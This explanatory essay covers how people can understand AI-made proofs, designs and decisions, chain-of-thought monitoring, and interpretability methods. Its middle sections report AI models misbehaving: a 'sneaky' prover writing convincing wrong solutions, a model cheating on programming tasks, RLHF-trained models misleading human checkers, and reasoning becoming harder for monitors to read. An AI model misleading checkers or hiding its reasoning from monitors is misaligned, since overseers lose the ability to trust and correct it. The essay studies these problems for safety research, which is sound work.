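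So machines improved what people know about a theorem that people had proved themselves. But reading the formal statement properly means reading about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and in November Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence for the definitions is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false and impossible to prove, as with the zeros in Fermat's theorem. It is still odd, because people normally use the statement to judge the proof.

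*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. If later proofs build on definitions that nobody has read, people could lose track of both what the theorems are about and why they are true.

Human proofs are not always easier to trust or digest. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, people using AI models reported problems with it.

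### Whose job it is to understand

The mathematician David Bessis worries that machine-checked proofs may carry no insight. Another mathematician, Daniel Litt, thinks understanding will become the mathematician's job. These views are compatible, at least in the short run. Bessis's worry applies to the Riemann proof as it stands, and Litt describes what people might do with it next. The views would conflict only if a proof contained nothing for people to find, or if nobody wanted to work on understanding it.

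De Toffoli and Duede go further than Bessis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that, by definition, people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it, so the 17.4 million lines are not yet a proof. This definition seems too strict. The lines give people an excellent reason to believe the theorem, and "proof" is the usual word for that. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians wanted more than a reason to believe the theorem, since most of them already believed it.

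Tao's proposal is closer to Litt's. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argues that mathematicians should give less credit for solving a problem first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing results. He says the most valuable part is giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". There are already signs of such work. Quanta Magazine reports that after Alpöge published another AI-assisted result, Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois Chicago wrote a note that streamlines and clarifies the argument. But the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid said that the effort to digest that proof and connect it with its formal version had only just begun.

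It is unclear whether enough people will want to digest proofs found by others. This work has traditionally earned much less prestige than finding proofs, and a young mathematician might reasonably wonder whether an AI system will soon write better explanations too. Readers would lose nothing if it did, as long as the explanations were true.

### Designs that work

Engineers can often test a design without understanding it, so there is less pressure in engineering and science to find an explanation. In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta, an electrical engineer at Princeton, and colleagues published an AI method for designing parts of wireless chips. Engineers usually combine standard shapes whose behaviour is well known, but the AI method decides separately for each small square of a grid whether to put metal there. The results look almost random. Some perform better than conventional designs, although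 Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them. Engineers know the physics and can simulate how a radio wave passes through any of these shapes, but they have no short explanation of why one pattern of squares works better than another, and there may not be one.

Physicists did solve a similar puzzle. Mario Krenn, Yehonatan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a computer search to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. One design included an extra ring, three kilometres long, in which light circulated before it reached the sensor. The physicists took months to work out what the ring was for. It appeared to reduce quantum noise by a principle that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimated that such a design could have made the existing LIGO detectors 10 to 15 per cent more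 sensitive.

Researchers have also used interpretability to get new knowledge out of a scientific model. In 2023, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues reported testing about 39,000 compounds for their ability to stop the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and training neural networks on the results. The networks then rated 12 million other compounds. For promising ones, the researchers searched for a small part of the molecule that was enough by itself to produce a high score. Chemists could recognise that part and look for it in other molecules, which they could not have done with a score alone. The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found a new structural class of antibiotics that worked against drug-resistant infections in mice.

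Interpreting the networks gave researchers a good hypothesis about which part of the molecule mattered, but didn't show how it kills bacteria. Much of that explanation came from further laboratory experiments, which suggested that the compounds disrupt the electrical gradient across the bacterium's membrane.

### Not yet understood, or impossible to understand

The Riemann proof was only two weeks old at the start of December 2026, so the fact that nobody understood it was no evidence that it was beyond human understanding. The physicists needed months to explain a single ring of light. Schut and colleagues' grandmasters sometimes failed to learn a chess idea from four examples, but they might have learned it from forty.

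If people just haven't digested a proof yet, it should get shorter as they work on it. Specialists will recognise long stretches as special cases of known theorems, replace them with a reference, and gradually agree about which steps are new. Eventually, someone should be able to use a new step to solve a different problem. The quasi-Riemann proof has already become shorter. The four-colour theorem is the best example of how much longer this can take. After fifty years of work by excellent mathematicians, even the version of its proof with the fewest cases still has hundreds of them, although people have learned to extend the argument.

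A proof might also stay obscure because nobody tries very hard to understand it. Suppose a team of specialists needed two weeks to understand each of OpenAI's 722 papers, about as long as the quasi-Riemann proof took. One team would need nearly 28 years to get through them all, but 28 teams could finish in about a year. If half the papers were still unexplained in 2030, we would need to know how many teams had tried before concluding anything about the limits of the human mind.

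An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities better than waiting would. Researchers could choose several AI proofs and give graduate students a month to study them with the best human and AI teachers available. A control group would spend the month on older work in the same field. Both groups would then attempt, without AI, new problems that the ideas in the proofs should help to solve. The grandmasters' puzzle test was similar but had no control group. If the first group did better, its members would have learned something they could use. If they did no better even when the teaching was extended to a year, and the same happened with proof after proof, there would be a much stronger case that some discoveries are beyond people.

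## Do simplified explanations stay true?

People who learn from an AI system's discoveries, or supervise its work, mostly read something shorter and simpler than the original. They hope this version can stand in for a system nobody can read, but it can fail to do so, as when OpenAI's written proof about fluid flow did not match the Lean proof.

A simplified explanation can help people check that an answer is right or show them how the system reached it. Researchers have made more progress on helping people check answers, at least in mathematics.

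### Training a model to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, it solved many more problems, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging those of a less heavily trained model.

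To fix this, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier. The prover plays either a helpful or a sneaky role. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier studies a mixture of right and wrong solutions, including some from earlier rounds, and learns to predict which are right.
2. The prover practises writing solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the helpful role it earns its reward for correct solutions, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones.

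The verifier is then trained on the sneaky solutions, so old tricks soon stop working and the prover has to find subtler ones. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly and then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it was using the father's multiplier to calculate Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, so its answer of 75 was wrong even though all the arithmetic was correct.

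The verifier gives each solution to a problem a score between 0 and 1. Kirchner and colleagues want the game to produce two properties. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and score 1. Soundness means that every incorrect solution that any similar prover could write scores 0. They prove that perfect players would end up with both properties. Suppose the verifier gave some incorrect solution a score above 0. The sneaky prover would start using that solution, and the verifier could then do better by rejecting it, so the players would not yet have settled on their final strategies. But real networks are not perfect players, and nobody can test a real verifier on every incorrect solution.

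The game did help people check solutions. Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 checkers, gave them 45 seconds per solution and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. As the helpful prover trained, the checkers judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained purely for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the legibility tax.

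Solutions written to be clear to a small model were also clearer to people, which is encouraging because nobody had trained the verifier to imitate a person. But most adults could solve these problems themselves in a few minutes. The experiment shows that clear writing helps people check what they could have worked out themselves. It doesn't show whether clear writing would help someone read a proof they could never have found.

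The gap in computing power between prover and verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, the prover's solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. When the two were equal, the verifier stopped getting harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak for the method to work, although they couldn't rule out that better settings would have helped. If the same is true of human readers, the method could stop working as the gap between models and people grows, because people can't retrain themselves between rounds.

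Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. The solver learns only to get the right answer, and the translator rewrites its solution in a form that a weaker model can check. The solver's answers were right on 57.0 per cent of test problems before translation and 56.9 per cent after. A single model trained in roughly the original way got 22.3 per cent right.

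Most of this apparently huge improvement follows from the design, since the translator sees the solver's answer and only has to keep it. Kim and Lee also point out that their single model had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may account for much of its poor score. They used small, fairly old models. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but they ran no test with people, so we don't know whether anyone would find them easier to check.

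Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution. This is a much weaker requirement than reporting how the solver reached that answer. If the solver guessed, the translator could write a neat derivation of the guess, and it would still count as faithful. When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43 per cent of the test problems, the translator has to argue for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that it is then doing the same job as the sneaky translator.

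Whether an explanation shows how a model reached its answer may not matter much for a mathematics problem, because a valid derivation makes the answer right however the model found it. It matters a great deal when a bank rejects someone's loan application. The applicant wants to know what decided the case, and a persuasive argument that played no part in the decision would mislead them. To find out what a model did, people need some trace of the process, and the chain of thought is the most readable one available.

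### Why written reasoning can be informative

Korbak (2025), an OpenAI researcher, gives two reasons in a talk called *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. First, transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. This limits how many steps of calculation they can do in a row before writing something. Hard problems take more steps than that, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person multiplying two long numbers writes down the carried digits. Second, models have been bad at keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

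How a model is trained can also help keep its explanations true, so OpenAI tries not to supervise the chain of thought during training. Pachocki says this policy led the company to hide the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, to avoid pressure to make it presentable. OpenAI was trying to keep the reasoning honest for its own monitors.

None of this guarantees that the text is a full or accurate report. A model can do easy reasoning entirely in its activations, and text can help a model reach an answer without describing how it got there. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. On new questions, the models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits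 Thread* described Claude as having a small set of internal representations that it can report on, "atop a much larger volume of automatic processing". If so, even an honest report from the model would leave out most of what happens inside it.

To be useful for monitoring, a model's written reasoning only has to include the parts that reveal misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. GPT-4o could catch o3-mini cheating, often much more effectively than a monitor that saw only o3-mini's actions and outputs. But Korbak warns that developers would undermine this method by using such a monitor to score a model during training, since the model might learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving acceptably.

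In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which presents readable reasoning as a valuable but fragile opportunity for AI safety. At the time, nobody had a good way to tell whether that opportunity was being lost.

### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published that December, describes 13 evaluations that cover 24 test environments. In each one, a monitor (another AI model) tries to work out something about a model's behaviour that the researchers already know. There are three types:

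- **Intervention:** researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- **Process:** a problem has only a few possible solutions, which experts list in advance, and the monitor has to say which one the model used.
- **Outcome-property:** researchers can measure a property of the result directly, such as whether the code cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

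OpenAI scores the monitor by multiplying the share of true cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything catches every true case but clears nothing, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. Flipping a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, and a monitor that gets 90 per cent of each kind right scores 0.81.

Most of the leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone. Models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor. Two of OpenAI's large runs of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks for reward, did not seriously reduce monitorability. There were exceptions, such as a test of whether models adjust their moral judgements to please the user, where monitorability was very low.

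The trend with model size was more worrying. OpenAI trained a family of models using amounts of pretraining compute that varied about a hundredfold, and compared them at equal levels of ability. The larger models were generally harder to monitor, probably because a larger network can do more computation per token and so needs to write less. A developer could therefore make monitoring easier by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. This would take more computing power and might slightly reduce ability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and one didn't fit the trend, so the size of this tax is rather uncertain.

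Researchers could also learn more by asking a model about its work afterwards, for example whether it had used a hint. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply than when it also saw the reasoning behind it, so the replies left out some of what the reasoning revealed. This is rather discouraging for anyone who hopes to understand an AI system by talking to it.

### The decline in 2026

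Early in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September it released GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the new model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the drop to shorter and less informative reasoning. When Astra wrote at length, its chain of thought was usually about as revealing as Sol's, although it remained less faithful or less clear in a few environments. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. But monitors that saw both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's do in practice, generally did worse with Astra.

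These scores can be misleading because they also depend on the monitor. On one set of impossible programming tasks, Astra seemed easier to monitor than Sol at longer lengths. The researchers then found that the monitor had wrongly flagged Sol in cases where Sol's reasoning mentioned hacks that Sol had later removed.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra. It measured how long a mathematics competition problem could take people to solve before a model without written reasoning failed half the time. The limit was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, more than eight times as long. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its result. If the figure is even roughly right, models no longer need to write down a lot of the reasoning that they once had to.

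The institute also found that Astra could follow instructions about the form of its reasoning on 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. This weakens Korbak's second reason for trusting the reasoning text, that models could hardly control what they wrote there. It doesn't show that Astra hides anything in ordinary use, and the institute didn't claim that it does. Astra's written reasoning is generally still understandable, but it is compressed and contains more unclear phrases.

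The reasoning text of Anthropic's models also seems to be getting harder to understand. A Hacker News commenter quotes the company as saying that Claude Mythos 5's reasoning text is "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon.

Outsiders see even less, because OpenAI gives them only summaries of reasoning that is already a simplified account. In the institute's longest simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing.

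OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This could be because it behaved better, or partly because monitors had less reasoning text to read. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI bases important evidence for Astra's alignment on the same kind of monitoring that it reports has become less effective. The objection has some merit, but many bad actions are visible without any reasoning text, and monitors have become better at catching those. The objection applies most to things that barely show in a model's actions, such as whether it knows that it is being tested.

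### Reasoning that never becomes words

Astra's design has also attracted criticism. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* that part of the model uses recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer passes information through its layers once, writes a token, and then takes that token as input. A looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers directly back into the same block several times before writing a token.

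A 60-layer network that runs 20 of its layers four times gives each token 40 + 4 × 20 = 120 layers of calculation instead of 60, without producing any extra text for people to read. Developers like this looping because it lets a model of a given size do more, and Kahn reports that looped models have matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. But looping also reduces the model's need to reason in writing, which was the stronger of the two reasons for trusting the chain of thought.

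Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, said other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said reading chains of thought had been one of the few ways to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. If those agents had reasoned entirely in activations, investigators could still have listed the agents' actions but would have had much more trouble finding out the reasons for them.

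OpenAI doesn't think that the architecture caused the drop in monitorability. Pachocki gives three other reasons:

- Models increasingly mix their private reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
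- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline, but not all of it. It estimates that general progress would have taken Astra to between five and nine minutes on the institute's mathematics test, not 30.9. It also finds that the losses are concentrated in tests where frank reasoning could count against the model, such as those about destructive actions. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, although possible contamination makes the mathematics figure weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI's explanation is hardly reassuring, because if intelligence alone caused the drop, the next model will probably bring another one, whereas developers could reverse a mistake in training or design.

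Pachocki hopes to slow or reverse the decline by working out how different training goals affect the reasoning, and by training monitors that read a model's activations as well as its words. The system card says that OpenAI is looking for ways to encourage clear reasoning without teaching models to disguise it, and that there is "real uncertainty" about whether this will be enough. Kokotajlo wants an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Developers could also accept the monitorability tax by using smaller models that write out more reasoning, but a company that did this alone would have slower or more expensive products than its competitors.

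These remedies are in some tension with the prover–verifier work, because rewarding a model for clear reasoning may make that reasoning less faithful. This problem was one reason Kirchner and colleagues suggested a separate translator in 2024. Developers could then train only the polished version for readers and leave the rough reasoning untouched for monitors. Readers would be mistaken to treat the polished version as a record of how the model thinks.

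### How people respond to explanations

Even a faithful explanation helps only if people use it well. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of reviews or answer questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

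In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. This is understandable because people who give detailed answers often know the subject, but a language model can produce detail very easily.

Explanations that point to faults seem to work better. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found many more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms that a model had written. Readers can check the fault a criticism identifies, whereas an argument for an answer gives them reasons to stop looking. Critics can also invent problems, but checking an invented problem usually just wastes some time, while missing a real one may do much more harm.

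Training can make the bias towards acceptance worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model with the standard method of rewarding answers that people are likely to prefer, then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge its work. After this training, people approved of more answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 per cent on questions about long passages and by 18 per cent on programming tasks. Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone, but it had learned, for instance, to write programs that passed the simple tests people tried and failed more thorough ones.

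The most likely reason training misled people here but helped them in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment is that the two methods rewarded different things. Wen and colleagues rewarded their model for answers that looked right, while Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their helpful prover for answers that looked right and were right, which they could check against an answer key. Their verifier also kept practising on deliberate fakes. When they left the answer key out of the prover's reward and rewarded it only for being convincing, its accuracy eventually fell below 20 per cent. A small pilot study found no sign that its solutions had become easier for people to judge either.

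So training for clarity seems safe where somebody can check the answers independently. But the questions people most need explained often have no known answer to check against. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that the habit of writing clearly, learned on checkable problems, would carry over to other subjects, but they tested only grade-school mathematics.

A correct and readable result can still leave people without much understanding. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and let about half use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the group without it averaged 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The assistant didn't save a statistically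 significant amount of time either.

These programmers could see the code and ask the assistant to explain any line of it. Those who asked about concepts, or who questioned the assistant about code it had written until they understood it, did much better on the quiz than those who handed over the whole job. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to these habits, so the better scores may partly reflect that those programmers were keener to learn. The trial was also short, and it measured what people learn about a new tool, not how well experienced programmers understand AI-written code in a field they know. Still, it suggests that a good explanation is of little use to people who have no need to read it. As AI systems become more reliable, fewer people will need to read explanations day to day, and more people may be out of practice when something goes wrong.

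### When to trust a simplified account

The safest accounts to trust are those that readers can check without trusting the author, such as a proof that a mathematician can follow line by line. The same goes for a summary with quotations, as long as readers look them up and the summary hasn't left out the passages that matter.

An account of what the model itself did needs more support, because the reader usually can't check it directly. The chain of thought deserves some trust when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, nobody has rewarded the model for how that reasoning looks, and researchers have recently tested that particular model. Any of these conditions can stop holding when a new model comes out. The institute's result suggests that a half-hour mathematics problem may have been too hard for Sol to do without writing out its reasoning, but not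 for Astra.

A simplified explanation stays true as long as it names what made the difference to the outcome. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that its model rejected her because of a missed payment. That explanation is wrong if she makes up the payment, reapplies with everything else unchanged and is rejected again because the real reason was her postcode.

This suggests a test in which researchers would take 400 decisions by a model and make one realistic change to each case, such as a different postcode or a cleared debt. They would run the model again to see whether its decision changed, and keep the results secret. One group of readers would see the original case, the decision and the model's explanation, and would predict the effect of the change. A second group would make the same predictions without the explanation. A third group would get an equally fluent explanation,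 written by another model to justify the decision without any information about how the first model had reached it. All the readers would say how confident they were.

Suppose readers without an explanation predict 60 per cent of the results correctly. If readers with the model's own explanation predict 75 per cent, the explanation contains information about the model. If readers with the explanation also get 60 per cent but feel much more confident, the explanation is doing harm. If the substitute explanations work as well as the real ones, readers are probably learning what a sensible decision would look like, which helps only as long as the model's decisions are sensible.

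## How researchers look inside a model

Researchers can see every number inside a model, but they still need a way to turn its activations into something people can understand. They then need to check whether that interpretation is true, usually by changing some activations and running the model again.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can start with a single neuron, which is one of the numbers that a layer of the network computes. But a language model's neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*. This is probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts, which is called superposition.

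This can work because a concept can be a direction in the space of activations. A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts hardly interfere with each other as long as only a few are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation *x*, which is a list of numbers, as

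*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*

Each *dᵢ* is a direction that stands for one feature, and *fᵢ* is how strongly that feature is present, which is never negative. The offset *b* is the same for every activation. An SAE may have millions of directions, but for any one activation nearly all the strengths should be zero. Training adjusts the SAE to minimise

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*

where *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of *x*. The first term is the squared error and the second is a charge for using features. Researchers choose *λ*, which sets how high the charge is. Every direction has length 1, so the SAE can't avoid the charge by using longer directions and smaller strengths. Newer SAEs use other penalties, but the idea is the same.

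Suppose a tiny model has two neurons and represents three concepts: French as (1, 0), cookery as (0, 1) and contracts as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both French and contracts, so its value alone doesn't reveal which is present. Now suppose that, after subtracting *b*, the activation is (3, 4). Two descriptions fit it perfectly:

| Description | Squared error | Charge (*λ* = 0.1) | Loss |
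|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts at strength 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| French at strength 3, cookery at strength 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The SAE will use the contracts feature because that takes one feature instead of two. But if the text was a French recipe, this is wrong, even though the reconstruction is perfect. Such coincidences should be much rarer in a model with thousands of neurons. Still, the loss only rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features, whether or not the model itself uses those features.

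The result also depends on *λ*. If one concept is present with true strength *s*, the loss is (*s* − *f*)² + *λf*, which is smallest when *f* = *s* − *λ*/2. So the SAE gives contracts a strength of 4.95 instead of 5, and it misses any lone concept weaker than 0.05. Raising *λ* to 1 would make it miss any weaker than 0.5. The size of the SAE matters too, because a larger one tends to split a broad feature into several narrower ones, and researchers have no agreed way to tell which set of features is right.

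Researchers, or another AI model, label each of an SAE's features by reading the passages on which it is most active and guessing what they have in common. They can check the guess by changing the feature's strength. In May 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude in which it had strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and that version mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

A feature can pass this kind of check and still not be the best tool for a job. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported using SAEs and linear probes, a much simpler method, to detect harmful requests, including kinds that were not in the training data. To make a probe, researchers collect activations from prompts already labelled harmful or harmless and find a single direction that separates the two. The probe was almost perfect, while classifiers that used a small number of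 SAE features did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Presumably the SAE had lost some of the relevant information or scattered it across many features.

However, a probe finds only what researchers already know to look for. They would need labelled examples of a hidden goal to train a probe for it. A probe can also detect information that the model encodes but never uses. The best argument for SAEs is that they might reveal something nobody had thought of.

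### Following an answer through the model

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. SAE features are also hard to trace because each typically combines a huge number of neurons, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out. They explored transcoders, which are related to SAEs but imitate a layer's calculation instead of just redescribing its activations.

In 2025 Anthropic used transcoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small model of the time, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated this in five steps:

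1. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the layers that process information at each token.
2. They ran the prompt with the transcoder in place of those layers, and added a correction wherever its output differed from the original's.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one, which is its strength times the weight of the connection. If "Texas" has strength 4 and its connection to "say Austin" has weight 0.5, it contributes 2. A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions.
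4. They removed features that hardly affected the answer, and grouped the rest under labels such as "Texas".
5. They changed these groups of features in the original model, to see whether its output changed as the diagram predicted.

In the diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it gave words that were not capitals.

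The most convincing test was to swap the middle step. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain this, so the model does use an intermediate "Texas" step. But the diagram also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut as well.

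The same method showed that Haiku can plan a rhyme. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the next line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they tried.

These are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Researchers at several other organisations have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

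One reason for the low success rate is that the transcoder is a rough imitation. Ameisen and colleagues tested one without corrections on an 18-layer model, using prompts that the model answered correctly but not very confidently. With the transcoder, the model chose the same next token as the original only half the time. The corrections make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words, so it shows what information moves from one word to another but not why.

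The corrections and the attention differ from prompt to prompt, so each diagram explains one answer to one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that similar mechanisms operate more widely, but can't guarantee it. In the Dallas experiment, swapping in features for places other than US states could also change the answer, which hints that the mechanism is reused. But the researchers had to turn some of those features up further, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the mechanism.

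A transcoder can predict the model's behaviour correctly while misrepresenting how the model computes it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model whose true workings are known. The transcoder turned a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations, partly because this lowered the training penalty on active features. The evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary. If it does, it would tend to hide middle steps rather than invent them, so the "Texas" step is probably real. The direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful, because it could be partly an artefact of the transcoder.

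All this limits how much researchers can learn about a model's safety when tracing finds no problems. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that tracing would catch a quarter of such mechanisms with no false alarms. If researchers find nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that failing to find problems would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

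### Asking another model

Tracing one answer can take a trained person an hour or two, plus time for checking. An activation oracle is much quicker to use. It is a copy of a model, trained to answer ordinary questions about the original's activations, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put a placeholder in the oracle's prompt for each activation they want to ask about. As the oracle processes the placeholder, they add the recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*:

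*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The double bars mean length. The formula rescales *v* to the same length as *h*, so that activations from different sources all have a similar strength.

The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones. The researchers had the original text, so they always knew the right answer.

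The harder test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word only 21 per cent of the time, but the best earlier interpretability method did so just 4 per cent of the time. In another test, a model followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle scored 59 per cent against 52. These are impressive results for a single question, especially since the oracle had not been trained on activations from models with this kind of extra training.

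Nobody had trained the oracle to say that it didn't know, so it often gave wrong answers as readily as right ones. Even a right answer can mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. For example, an oracle asked whether a model suspected a customer of lying might reconstruct the customer's message and report its own judgment instead of the model's. The secret-word test largely avoids this problem because the word appeared nowhere in the text.

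When an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is also weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can describe, and reports that further training can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts.

The wording of a question also affects an oracle's answer, and the question can supply material for a made-up explanation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings could shift the oracles' scores by about 10 per cent. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident but invented explanation about memorable brand names.

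### From numbers to words and back

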